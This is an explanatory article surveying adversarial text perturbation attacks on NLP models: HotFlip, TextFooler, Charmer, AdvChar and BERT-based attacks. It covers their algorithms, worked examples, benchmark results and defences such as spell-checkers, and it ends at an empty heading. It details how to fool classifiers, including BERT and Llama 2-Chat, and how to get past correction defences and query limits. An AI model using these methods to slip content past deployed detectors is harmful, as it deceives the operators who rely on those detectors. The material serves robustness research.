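# Adversarial text perturbations: attacks on classifiers, translators and dialogue systems

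## What a text perturbation attack is

A text perturbation attack makes a language-processing model fail by slightly changing its input. The attacker takes a text that the model handles correctly and alters a letter or a word so that the model gives a wrong answer but a human reader still finds the same meaning. Researchers call the change a perturbation, the altered text an adversarial example, and the model under attack the target model. Since the second half of the 2010s, they have attacked text classifiers, which sort texts into a few classes (such as positive and negative reviews), and systems that write text, such as machine translators and dialogue systems.

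A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, rated the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, to replace "Perfect" with "Spotless". The same classifier then rated the sentence negative with 100% confidence. A character-level attack would instead misspell the word, perhaps as "Perfcet".

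Both attackers want to flip the label from positive to negative. The misspeller hopes that people will read past a typo that turns the word into a string the model does not recognise, while the synonym attacker hopes that they will accept "spotless" as another way of saying "perfect". In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) cut the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8% with a single chosen character edit per text.

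### Why text differs from images

The idea came from computer vision. An image classifier reads numbers, the brightness values of the pixels, and an attacker can shift each of them by an amount too small for the eye. A documentation page, TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, includes the usual demonstration: a photograph of a pig, with a little calculated noise on top, still looks like the same pig, and the classifier labels it an airliner. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) puts the attacker's problem in one line:

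minimise ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x) = l, f(x′) = l′, l ≠ l′

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, f the model, and l and l′ two different labels. With an image, the distance ‖x − x′‖ is easy to compute from the pixel differences. The attacker can then find x′ by following the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error changes as each pixel value increases.

A text consists of tokens, the units a model reads: words, pieces of words or single characters. The model turns each token into a word embedding, a list of numbers that places words used in similar contexts close together. A small step along the gradient for those numbers almost always ends at a point where no word lies. For example, there is no word one hundredth of the way from "perfect" to "spotless". The attacker therefore has to jump to another word, and the gradient only estimates the effect. *Token-Modification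 Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) explains that this estimate is the dot product of the gradient with the difference between the new embedding and the old one. It is accurate only if the model's error changes roughly in a straight line between the two and every other word is held fixed. Roth and colleagues think that neither condition usually holds, yet attacks that choose changes this way, such as HotFlip, usually succeed.

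Distance is the harder problem because a reader can notice any change to a text, as Alzantot and Sharma (2018) pointed out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. The attacker therefore can't rely on making the change small and has to preserve meaning. Closeness between embeddings is a poor guide to meaning because opposites can appear in the same contexts. Roth and colleagues give "fast" and "slow" as an example of such neighbours. Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted after training to pull synonyms together and push merely related words apart.

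Even so, changing one word can change a sentence's meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give the example "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?", which differs from Shakespeare's line by a single word. They also found changes in meaning in TextFooler's output. In one film review, "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier changed its rating from positive to negative. A human reader might well agree with the new rating, in which case the model has made no mistake.

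### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack, a software library by Morris and colleagues, rebuilds published attacks from four kinds of interchangeable parts: a goal, a set of allowed changes (called the transformation), a set of constraints, and a search method. This division has become a convenient way to describe any attack on text.

Whether an attack succeeds depends on its goal. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it causes any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label chosen in advance. Attacks on translation systems can have more varied goals. In an example that Roth and colleagues take from earlier work, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in an English sentence made a system write "22°C" in its German translation, which turned a complaint about dangerous heat into one about a mild day.

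The allowed changes are the edits an attacker can make, such as swapping neighbouring letters or replacing a word with an entry from a thesaurus. Constraints then rule out results that differ too much from the original. Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds, which require the text to keep its meaning, stay grammatical, overlap closely with the original, or arouse no suspicion. Which of these matter depends on the attacker's situation. For example, somebody trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs good grammar, while somebody distributing an illegal PDF can ignore suspicion because the readers know the file has been doctored and do not mind.

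The search method determines which moves to try and in what order. Trying every combination is impractical because ten candidate synonyms for each of twenty words give 11²⁰ possible texts. Four attacks from the library show how the parts combine.

| Attack | Goal | Allowed changes | Constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | wrong label | insert, delete, swap or substitute characters | number of character edits | most influential words first |
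| TextFooler | wrong label | replace words with neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | embedding distance, same part of speech, sentence similarity | most influential words first |
| Alzantot's genetic attack | wrong label | replace words with neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | share of words changed, embedding distance, fluency | genetic algorithm, which recombines the better candidates |
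| Morpheus | lowest possible translation score | change the inflection of words | no specific limit | best single change at each step |

Examining an attack's parts separately can reverse a comparison. TextFooler's inventors reported a higher success rate than the genetic attack's, which suggested that TextFooler had a better search method. But when Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both, the genetic search succeeded more often. TextFooler's lead had come from looser constraints. They also tightened TextFooler's constraints until human judges mostly agreed that the meaning was preserved. Its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so success rates mean little unless the constraints are reported with them.

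### What the attacker can observe

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights or gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs, called queries, and see the outputs. Some models return a score for every class. Others return only the winning class, and an attack limited to that output is a hard-label attack. The distinction matters in practice because most commercial services do not return scores, according to *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

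Scores make the search fairly simple. The attacker deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the correct class falls:

importance of word i = (score of the correct class with word i) − (score without it)

For "Perfect performance by the actor" this takes six queries, one for the full sentence and five for the shortened versions. The attacker then tries replacements, starting with the most important word.

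An attacker who sees only the label learns almost nothing from deleting a word, because the classifier usually still returns "positive". Hard-label attacks therefore tend to start by replacing words with random synonyms until the label flips, even if the text then reads badly. They then restore original words wherever the label stays flipped, and look for better substitutes in the remaining places. Guo and colleagues also keep a running count of the positions where a change has flipped the label, and use it to choose what to try next.

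Queries cost money, and a burst of nearly identical inputs may expose the attacker. Published attacks now often work within a query budget. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, state the hard-label task as four conditions on an altered text X′ of an original X with correct label y:

f(X′) ≠ y, Pert(X, X′) ≤ ρ, Sim(X, X′) ≥ τ, Q ≤ B

The model must get the label wrong, the share of changed words must not exceed ρ, the measured similarity of meaning must be at least τ, and the number of queries Q must stay within the budget B.

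The query budget can change a result as much as the constraints do. Guo and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier on film reviews of about 20 words. TextFooler, which could see the classifier's scores, succeeded on 13.69% of the reviews with 50 queries each, on 51.87% with 100 and on 73.24% with 150. The hard-label attacks, which see only the predicted label and all began with the same random replacement, reached 90.66% with only 50 queries, but their texts were worse. One early hard-label method changed 31% of the words, against 11% for TextFooler. When ten volunteers read hard-label examples made with 100 queries, they assigned the original sentiment only 63% to 70% of the time, depending on the method. Some of the original reviews may have been ambiguous, but GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of them correctly, so the attacks had probably changed the meaning of many.

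A weak attack can likewise make a defence look more effective than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests a retriever, a model that ranks documents for a search query, before and after adversarial training (training on attacked inputs). The training seemed to reduce attack success sharply when the attack kept 8 candidate texts at a time and stopped after 128 steps, but the reduction was much smaller with 16 candidates and 512 steps.

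### Measuring success

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly. An attacker then attacks those 900 and makes the classifier mislabel 720 of them, leaving 180 correct.

Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly, here 180 / 1,000 = 18%. Papers calculate attack success rate in two ways. Dividing the 720 flips by the 900 inputs that the model originally classified correctly gives 80%, while dividing by all 1,000 gives 72%. Both rates can also be calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack: 90% − 18% = 72%, and 72% / 90% = 80%.

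An attack's success rate is better calculated over only the inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack. If all inputs are counted, a poor classifier looks robust because the attacker has few correct predictions to change. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) uses the smaller denominator so that a model's ordinary accuracy does not distort the measure of its robustness. Chen and colleagues and the TextAttack library also skip inputs that the model gets wrong from the start. In a run described in TextAttack's documentation, DeepWordBug attacked an older type of neural classifier on 200 film reviews. The model misclassified 43 of them before the attack, and the attack flipped 128 of the other 157. That gives a success rate of 81.5% and an accuracy under attack of 14.5%. Over all 200 reviews,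 the success rate would be 64%.

Some definitions allow a third answer. The formula in *LimeAttack* (2023) divides the number of inputs whose attacked versions get a wrong label by the total number of inputs in the dataset. If that dataset were the full 1,000 inputs above, the model's 100 original errors could also count as successes, and the rate would be 82%.

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, give both standard definitions of success rate, one in their formal statement of the problem and the other in their list of metrics. They ran TextFooler against a BERT model on 100 inputs. The model classified 48 correctly, and the attack flipped 45 of those. They report this as a 93.75% success rate, but their other definition would give 45%. The task had two classes, so the model's 48% accuracy is about what random guessing would achieve,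 and flipping its answers tells us little about a working classifier. Their 0% success rate against RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, is based on only seven attacked inputs. An attack that works one time in three would fail on all seven about 6% of the time.

None of these figures measures whether the altered texts kept their meaning. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) therefore adds a "real" success rate, an estimate that discounts label flips where human annotators judge the meaning has changed. The closer this rate is to the ordinary success rate, the larger the share of reported successes that preserved meaning.

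### Two kinds of feedback

In all the attacks described so far, the target model reads one text and returns one answer. In a conversation, the model reads the newest message along with the history, meaning all earlier messages from both sides. A static attack alters an input that is fixed before the model responds, while in an interactive attack the attacker's later messages depend on the model's earlier replies.

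An attack that searches by repeated queries is static rather than interactive, however many queries it takes. The attacker uses the last score to choose each trial text, but the model processes each query independently. It classifies "Spotless performance by the actor" the same way whether or not somebody has just tried "Perfcet". Once the search is over, the finished text works without the earlier queries. Chen and colleagues run several attacks one after another on the same sentence, but this is also static because each attack starts from the unmodified original.

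In a conversation, a model's replies feed back into its input in a different way. Suppose a buyer offers 40 for a bicycle and a model acting as the seller asks for 55. The buyer's next message responds to the 55, and the model then reads the offer, its own price and the new message before writing its next turn. An adversarial opponent can use this to steer a negotiation agent over several turns. Changing a word in a stored transcript of the same negotiation would be static, because the later turns stay as recorded even if the model would now have asked for 60.

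A failed trial in a query search uses one query and doesn't affect the next, but a clumsy turn in a conversation stays in the history and may change the model's later replies. The attacker can avoid this by restarting the conversation. Each conversation then serves as a query, and the attacker can learn both from the replies within it and from the results of earlier conversations. Constraints are harder to carry over from query searches. A similarity constraint, for example, requires an original text, and a new turn written in response to the model has none.

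## HotFlip: choosing character changes from the model's gradient

HotFlip is a white-box attack that uses the target model's gradient to decide which character of a text to change. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *HotFlip* for classifiers that read text character by character. A 200-character article in an alphabet of 70 characters allows 200 × 69 = 13,800 single replacements, and trying them all takes 13,800 runs of the classifier. HotFlip estimates the effect of every replacement from one run and one gradient computation.

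### From letters to a gradient

The classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each letter of the alphabet. The entry for the letter that occurs is 1, and the rest are 0. With an alphabet of only a, b and c, the letter a is (1, 0, 0) and b is (0, 1, 0). Replacing a with b subtracts 1 from the first entry and adds 1 to the second, so the change is the vector (−1, 1, 0). When the vector covers the whole text, the entries for all the other characters are 0.

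Let J be the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The gradient has an entry for every place in every one-hot vector, equal to the rate at which J rises as the number in that place increases. HotFlip multiplies the gradient by the replacement vector, place by place, and adds up the results. The zeros remove all but two terms:

estimated rise in J = (−1) × (entry for a) + (+1) × (entry for b) = (entry for b) − (entry for a)

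The attacker has to subtract the entry for a because the new letter takes the old one's place. As an illustration, suppose a classifier reads the text "cab" and the gradient has these invented entries:

| Position | Current letter | Entry for a | Entry for b | Entry for c | Best replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | c → b: 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| 2 | a | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | a → b: 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7 |
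| 3 | b | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | b → a: 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |

HotFlip would choose the second position and produce "cbb". The largest entry in the table is 0.6, for "a" in the third position, but the "b" already there has an entry of 0.3, so replacing it gains only 0.3.

The 0.7 is only an estimate, because the gradient is reliable only for small changes to the input, and a flip is a large one. The attacker has to run the classifier on "cbb" to find the actual increase in loss.

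### Insertions, deletions and several changes

HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of replacements. Suppose the word "cab" is followed by an empty position, and the attacker inserts b at the front to make "bcab". The first position changes from c to b, the second from a to c, the third from b to a, and the fourth from empty to b. A deletion works the same way, except that the letters move left.

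The estimated rises for the first three places are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. If the fourth adds 0.1, the insertion scores 1.2, above the best flip's 0.7. But the insertion changes four places and the flip only one, so HotFlip divides each score by the length of its vector, √(2N) for N replacements. The insertion then scores 1.2/√8 ≈ 0.42 and the flip 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.49, so the flip ranks higher.

One change is often not enough to alter the label. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, which keeps several promising sequences of changes at once. With a beam width of 10, it keeps the ten best sequences at each step, computes a new gradient for each altered text and looks for the next change there. A sequence of three changes has the score

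score(c₁, c₂, c₃) = estimated rise from c₁ at x₀ + estimated rise from c₂ at x₁ + estimated rise from c₃ at x₂

where x₀ is the original text, x₁ the text after the first change and x₂ the text after the second.

The new gradients matter because changes interact. Adding the estimates for the two best flips in the table gives a rise of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, but the 0.4 was calculated for a change to the original word, "cab". If the classifier already fails to recognise "cbb", a second error in the same word may add almost nothing. Two other changes might have little effect separately but a large effect together. Beam search accounts for the changes already made, but each new estimate still treats a whole flip as a small step, and the errors add up along the sequence. It can also discard a first change that would have been effective only in combination with a second.

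For 20 changes to the 200-character article, a beam search of width 10 needs about 200 runs of the classifier and as many gradient computations. Computing the exact loss for every candidate would take about 2.8 million runs. However, HotFlip must start from scratch with every new text. *White-to-Black* (2019) tries to remove this drawback by training a second model on HotFlip's output.

### The news experiment

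Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, a collection of news articles in four classes: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. Their classifier builds a representation of each word from its characters and then reads the words in order with an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from word to word. HotFlip could change up to 10% of an article's characters. To avoid accidental changes of meaning, it could only create words outside the classifier's vocabulary.

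In one article about the South African township of Soweto, HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", and the classifier's answer went from World, with 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95%. The classifier was not very sure of that article before the change, and most articles needed more changes. On average, HotFlip changed 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in a 200-character article, to produce a wrong label with at least 50% confidence. Even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label, beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the articles. About 80% of the edits were replacements, and deletions outnumbered insertions two to one.

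A black-box attack that tried random character changes did clearly worse, but it was a weak baseline. A black-box attacker who can see scores and has enough queries can test every replacement and measure its exact effect, which is more accurate than estimating it from the gradient. The gradient's main advantage is that it saves computation.

To check whether the articles kept their meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to label 600 of them, half of which had been altered. The classifier had labelled all 600 originals correctly and all 300 altered versions incorrectly. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered articles and 85.71% on the altered ones, so people could still tell the topic. These figures don't show whether the workers noticed the misspellings. A topic is also probably easier to recover from damaged text than a sentence's exact meaning.

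Adversarial training helped, but not enough to make the classifier safe:

| Added to training | Error on unaltered articles | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise in the character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip's changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's changes also made the classifier slightly better on ordinary articles. To save time, the researchers used a single gradient to apply all the training flips to a text at once, ignoring how the flips interact. The attack at test time used beam search instead, and they think this difference is the main reason almost seven in ten attacks still succeeded.

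The representations of misspelled words suggest why character-level classifiers are so fragile. After HotFlip changed "local" to "loral", the words with the closest representations included "moral" and "coral" but not "local". Likewise, "taln", changed from "talk", was close to "tall" and "tale". A character-level classifier computes a representation for any string, so a misspelling can be represented much like a different word, whereas a word-level classifier would usually replace it with the same marker it uses for other unknown words.

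HotFlip can also replace whole words if the one-hot vectors stand for words instead of letters. With strict limits on similarity and grammar, however, changing one or two words fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. Ebrahimi and colleagues later extended the character attack to machine translation.

### What subword tokens change

BERT and most later language models read subword tokens. Their tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually give a common word one token and break rarer strings into pieces. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is a single token, but the misspelling "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", so inserting one letter replaces the word's embedding with two unrelated ones.

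HotFlip's formula doesn't work for single letters in a model that takes tokens as input. The one-hot vectors represent tokens, so the gradient has no entry for inserting an "e" into "young". The insertion also changes the number of tokens and shifts all the later ones. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore consider HotFlip's way of ranking characters valid only for character-level models.

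An unusual split into tokens is not necessarily harmful by itself. According to *Broken Tokens?* (2025), the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct is robust to Chinese text split into single characters. A misspelling combines an unusual split with a wrong letter, which may be harder to recover from.

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models that differ only in their tokenisers, to isolate the tokeniser's effect. They tested the models on variations written by native speakers, such as typing errors and look-alike letters. Two unconventional tokenisers were much more robust than standard subword ones: ByT5, which splits text into bytes (one per unaccented English letter), and TokenMonster, which looks ahead before choosing a split.

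Models that read smaller units can be more vulnerable when an attacker chooses the errors. When Pruthi and colleagues let an attacker pick the most damaging single edit in a film review, the accuracy of a word-level classifier fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, while that of a character-level one fell from 70.3% to 32.6%. The word-level classifier converts most misspellings of "beautiful" to the same unknown-word marker. A character-level or subword classifier receives each misspelling as a different input, so the attacker has more chances to find one that works.

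### Charmer and AdvChar

Charmer, the attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, works on subword models because it needs only the model's scores. It treats insertions, deletions and substitutions all as replacements. To do this, it first adds a placeholder before, between and after the characters, so that "Hello" becomes "_H_e_l_l_o_". Replacing a placeholder with a letter inserts that letter, and replacing a letter with a placeholder deletes it.

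Charmer then puts a space in each position in turn, or deletes the space if there is already one there, and measures how much the highest wrong-class score rises relative to the correct class's score. It keeps the 20 positions with the largest increases, tries every character at each and makes the most damaging edit. If the label has not changed, it tests all the positions again on the altered text to account for interactions between edits.

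Sentences in SST-2, a dataset drawn from film reviews, have about 214 positions on average, and the alphabet has 55 characters. One edit therefore takes about 214 + 20 × 56 ≈ 1,330 queries, where the 56th option is deletion. Trying every option at every position would take about 12,000. Even 1,330 is far more than the 50 to 150 queries per text in the hard-label tests by Guo and colleagues, so Charmer would be expensive or conspicuous against a service that counts queries.

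Charmer had a 100% success rate against BERT on SST-2, with an average of 1.47 character edits. TextFooler reached 95%, but its word replacements amounted to 17 character edits. A faster version of Charmer succeeded in 93.5% to 97.1% of attacks on Llama 2-Chat 7B, a 2023 language model, across three classification tasks.

Some of these successful attacks may have changed the meaning of the text. In one example, Charmer turned "are not able to be searched" into "are Got able to be searched", which removes the negation. Abad Rocamora and colleagues count edits and measure similarity with an automatic sentence encoder, but a single edit to a short word can change the meaning more than several edits elsewhere.

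*AdvChar* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) needs far fewer queries, but the target system must return an explanation with each label, such as a colour map of the words that most influenced the label. The attacker uses the explanation to rank the words, replaces a character in the top word with a similar-looking one, and moves on to the next word if the label has not changed. AdvChar also keeps the ranking close to the original, so that somebody who checks the explanation sees nothing unusual.

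The researchers tested AdvChar on seven classifiers, including BERT and GPT-2. On SST-2, average success rates ranged from 65% to 73% depending on the explanation method, with about two changed characters and 18 to 61 queries per text. AdvChar succeeded in 75% of attacks on BERT and 71% on CANINE, which reads characters without a subword tokeniser, so subword splitting can't be the only reason that misspellings work. AdvChar would not have its ranking if the target system gave no explanations.

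### Spell-checkers against character attacks

According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, character attacks lost favour partly because researchers thought spelling correction would stop them. Pruthi and colleagues found some evidence for this when they placed a model that recognises misspelled words in front of BERT, which raised accuracy under their one-edit attack from 45.8% to 75%. An open-source spell-checker called After the Deadline raised it to 67%.

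However, their attacker could not change the first or last letter of a word, or change words of fewer than four letters at all. These rules come from research on reading, which found that people can understand words with jumbled middles if the first and last letters stay in place, but a spammer has no reason to follow them.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer under five such rules and then dropped them one at a time. They tested it against the word recogniser and against robust encodings, a 2020 defence that groups similar spellings before classification.

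| Rules for Charmer | Success against word recogniser | Success against robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five rules | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| May change short words | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| May change the same word twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| May change last characters | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| May change first characters | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| May use more than lowercase letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| No rules | 100% | 100% |

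The word recogniser failed most of the time even with all the rules in place, perhaps because Charmer could make up to ten edits, while Pruthi and colleagues had tested one or two. Robust encodings almost completely stopped the restricted attack, but failed in most cases once the attack could change first letters. Both defences also lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text, from 92.4% to 88.5% with the word recogniser and 83.9% with robust encodings.

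Spaces cause particular trouble. When Charmer changed "charming" to "ch rming", the word recogniser treated it as two words and produced "cold running", though most people would still read "charming". The 100% success rates may include some edits that changed the meaning, but a wrong first letter or a stray space is an ordinary typing error. Character attacks therefore still matter, because these correctors work best against attackers who make only the errors their designers expected.

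AdvChar's look-alike characters are easier to undo. Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested a filter that converts such characters to ordinary letters and removes accents and invisible characters. It cut the attack's success rate on SST-2 to 14% for BERT and 22% for GPT-2. The filter doesn't correct spelling, so it would probably do little against an attacker who replaces one ordinary letter with another.

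## TextFooler: replacing words with synonyms

Attackers can get past a spelling corrector by swapping words for synonyms, because the altered sentence contains only real words. HotFlip rarely succeeded this way. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) had far more success with TextFooler, a black-box attack described in *Is BERT Really Robust?* that needs only the target model's scores.

TextFooler starts with the most important word, collects synonyms for it, discards those that don't fit the sentence, and tries the rest on the target model. If none of them changes the label, it keeps the one that most lowers the model's confidence in the original label and goes on to the next word.

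### Ranking the words

TextFooler ranks words by the deletion scores described earlier, with one addition. If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler also counts the rise in the new class's score:

importance = (fall in the correct class's score) + (rise in the new class's score, if the label changes)

Suppose a classifier gives the film review "a gentle film with a moving story" a positive score of 0.95.

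| Deleted word | Positive score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| moving | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| gentle | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| story | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.02 |

If deleting "moving" had lowered the positive score to 0.40, the label would have become negative, and its importance would have been (0.95 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.05) = 1.10. Because of the extra term, words whose deletion alone flips the label rank at the top of the list.

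TextFooler also scores "a" and "with" but then drops them from the ranking. They are stop words, common function words that an attacker can rarely replace without breaking the grammar.

### Choosing a replacement

For "moving", TextFooler looks up the 50 closest words in the counter-fitted embeddings. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Jin and colleagues set the minimum similarity at 0.7.

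TextFooler then discards candidate replacements that are a different part of speech from the original word. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the earlier text, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers. If the similarity is too low, TextFooler discards the candidate.

| Candidate for "moving" | Outcome |
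|---|---|
| emotion | discarded as a noun |
| relocating | discarded for low sentence similarity |
| touching | positive score falls to 0.80 |
| poignant | positive score falls to 0.62 |

"Relocating" is on the list because the embeddings have a single entry for "moving", regardless of its meaning in the sentence. Neither surviving candidate changes the label, so TextFooler replaces "moving" with "poignant", which lowers the score most. If no candidate had lowered the score, TextFooler would have kept "moving".

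The next word is "gentle". With "poignant" already in the sentence, suppose that replacing "gentle" with "tender" gives a positive score of 0.66, "mild" 0.46 and "soft" 0.38. Both "mild" and "soft" make the label negative, so TextFooler now chooses between them by similarity to the original sentence instead of by score. If "mild" is closer, TextFooler picks it even though "soft" lowers the score more, and the result is "a mild film with a poignant story".

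The attack takes 13 queries: one for the full sentence, seven for the deletions and five for the candidates that passed the filters. It is greedy and never undoes an earlier choice, so "poignant" stays in the sentence even if "mild" alone would have flipped the label.

Jin and colleagues describe the similarity filter as comparing each new sentence with the original, but their pseudocode compares it with the current altered version. Under the pseudocode's rule, ten small shifts in meaning could each pass the filter and add up to a large one. Even the two changes in the example are debatable, since a reviewer who calls a film "mild" is probably not praising it.

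### Results against BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of seven datasets. Five are for classification. In the other two, SNLI and MultiNLI, the model reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For these pairs, the table lists lengths for the second sentence only, the one TextFooler alters.

| Dataset | Average words | BERT's accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
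|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film review sentences) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News (topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI (matched genres) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

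The older word-level convolutional and LSTM classifiers did even worse. One got every attacked IMDB review wrong after TextFooler changed 3.5% of the words.

These percentages correspond to very different numbers of edits. TextFooler changed about three words per sentence on MR, but about a hundred in the average fake news article. BERT was also most robust on fake news detection. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake one as real, which is what a publisher of false stories would want.

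The ranking step makes the attack much stronger. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in random order, BERT's accuracy under attack was 68.3% on MR instead of 11.5%, and 80.8% on AG's News instead of 12.5%. Removing the sentence similarity filter had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 6.2% and the average similarity score from 0.65 to 0.58. In the phrase "very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the filter was on and with "diction" when it was off.

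Jin and colleagues also had native English speakers rate 100 altered texts from MR and 100 from SNLI, with two judges for each task. The MR texts came from an attack on the LSTM, so only the SNLI ratings cover an attack on BERT.

| Human rating | MR (attack on LSTM) | SNLI (attack on BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of originals, out of 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of altered texts, out of 5 | 4.01 | 4.27 |
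| Same label for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity of meaning, from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The 85% means that people changed their own answer on about one SNLI pair in seven. Jin and colleagues describe how a swap that looks harmless can change the correct answer. If the first sentence mentions a kid in a red hat, "a kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not, because the kid may be a boy. They also found replacements that were synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, as when "One man shows the ransom money" became "One man testify the ransom money".

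### Letting BERT propose the words

An embedding lookup gives the same neighbours for "moving" in every sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead takes its replacements from BERT, a masked language model trained to fill in hidden words from the words around them. For the gap in "a gentle film with a ___ story", such a model would probably rank "touching" well above "relocating". Li and colleagues used this method against classifiers built on BERT, and reported more success with fewer changed words than earlier attacks. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) also uses BERT's suggestions, both to replace words and to insert new ones.

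BAE takes its replacements from a masked language model, which predicts words that fit a gap in the sentence but may change its meaning, such as "boring" for "moving". Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, reran BAE on MR and found some changes of this kind. BAE turned "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" of filmmaking into "a short, naturally dramatic piece", and in another review it replaced "tears" with "greed". Both results are grammatical but change the reviewer's meaning. BAE lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 36.5%, with 63 queries per text and 14% of the words changed. This remaining accuracy is higher than in TextFooler's original test, but the constraints differed, so it does not show that BAE's source of words is worse.

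On SNLI, BERT's suggestions seem mainly to reduce the number of queries and word changes an attack needs. In a comparison in *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 5.7% with 16 queries per text, while TextFooler reduced it to 4.0% with 60. BERT-Attack changed fewer words (12.4% against 18.5%), but its texts scored slightly lower on automatic similarity to the originals (0.40 against 0.45).

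### Do the altered sentences keep their meaning?

Morris and colleagues asked readers a more direct question than Jin and colleagues had. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled a classifier and collected ten ratings per text from crowd workers. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, where 1 meant strongly disagree, 4 agree and 5 strongly agree.

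TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, a little above "not sure", and those of Alzantot's genetic attack averaged 2.70. TextFooler's score is much worse than the 0.91 similarity that Jin and colleagues had reported. Morris and colleagues attributed the gap to the wording of the question, because people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if one says something different. The choice of model may also have contributed, since Jin and colleagues took their film reviews from the attack on the LSTM, which needed slightly fewer changes than the attack on BERT.

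In ten randomly chosen attacks, the quality of TextFooler's substitutions was mixed. Some changed the meaning of the review. When "always watchable yet hardly memorable" became "always watchable yet just memorable", BERT changed its rating from negative to positive with 99.8% confidence, but a reader might well do the same. In another review, a story "powerful enough" to hold the audience became one "pompous enough" to do so. Other substitutions exposed a real weakness. Replacing "a passable date film" with "a presentable date film" changed the rating from negative to positive, although the two phrases are equally lukewarm.

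LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, also found more grammatical errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "they don't really want to knew".

### Tightening the constraints

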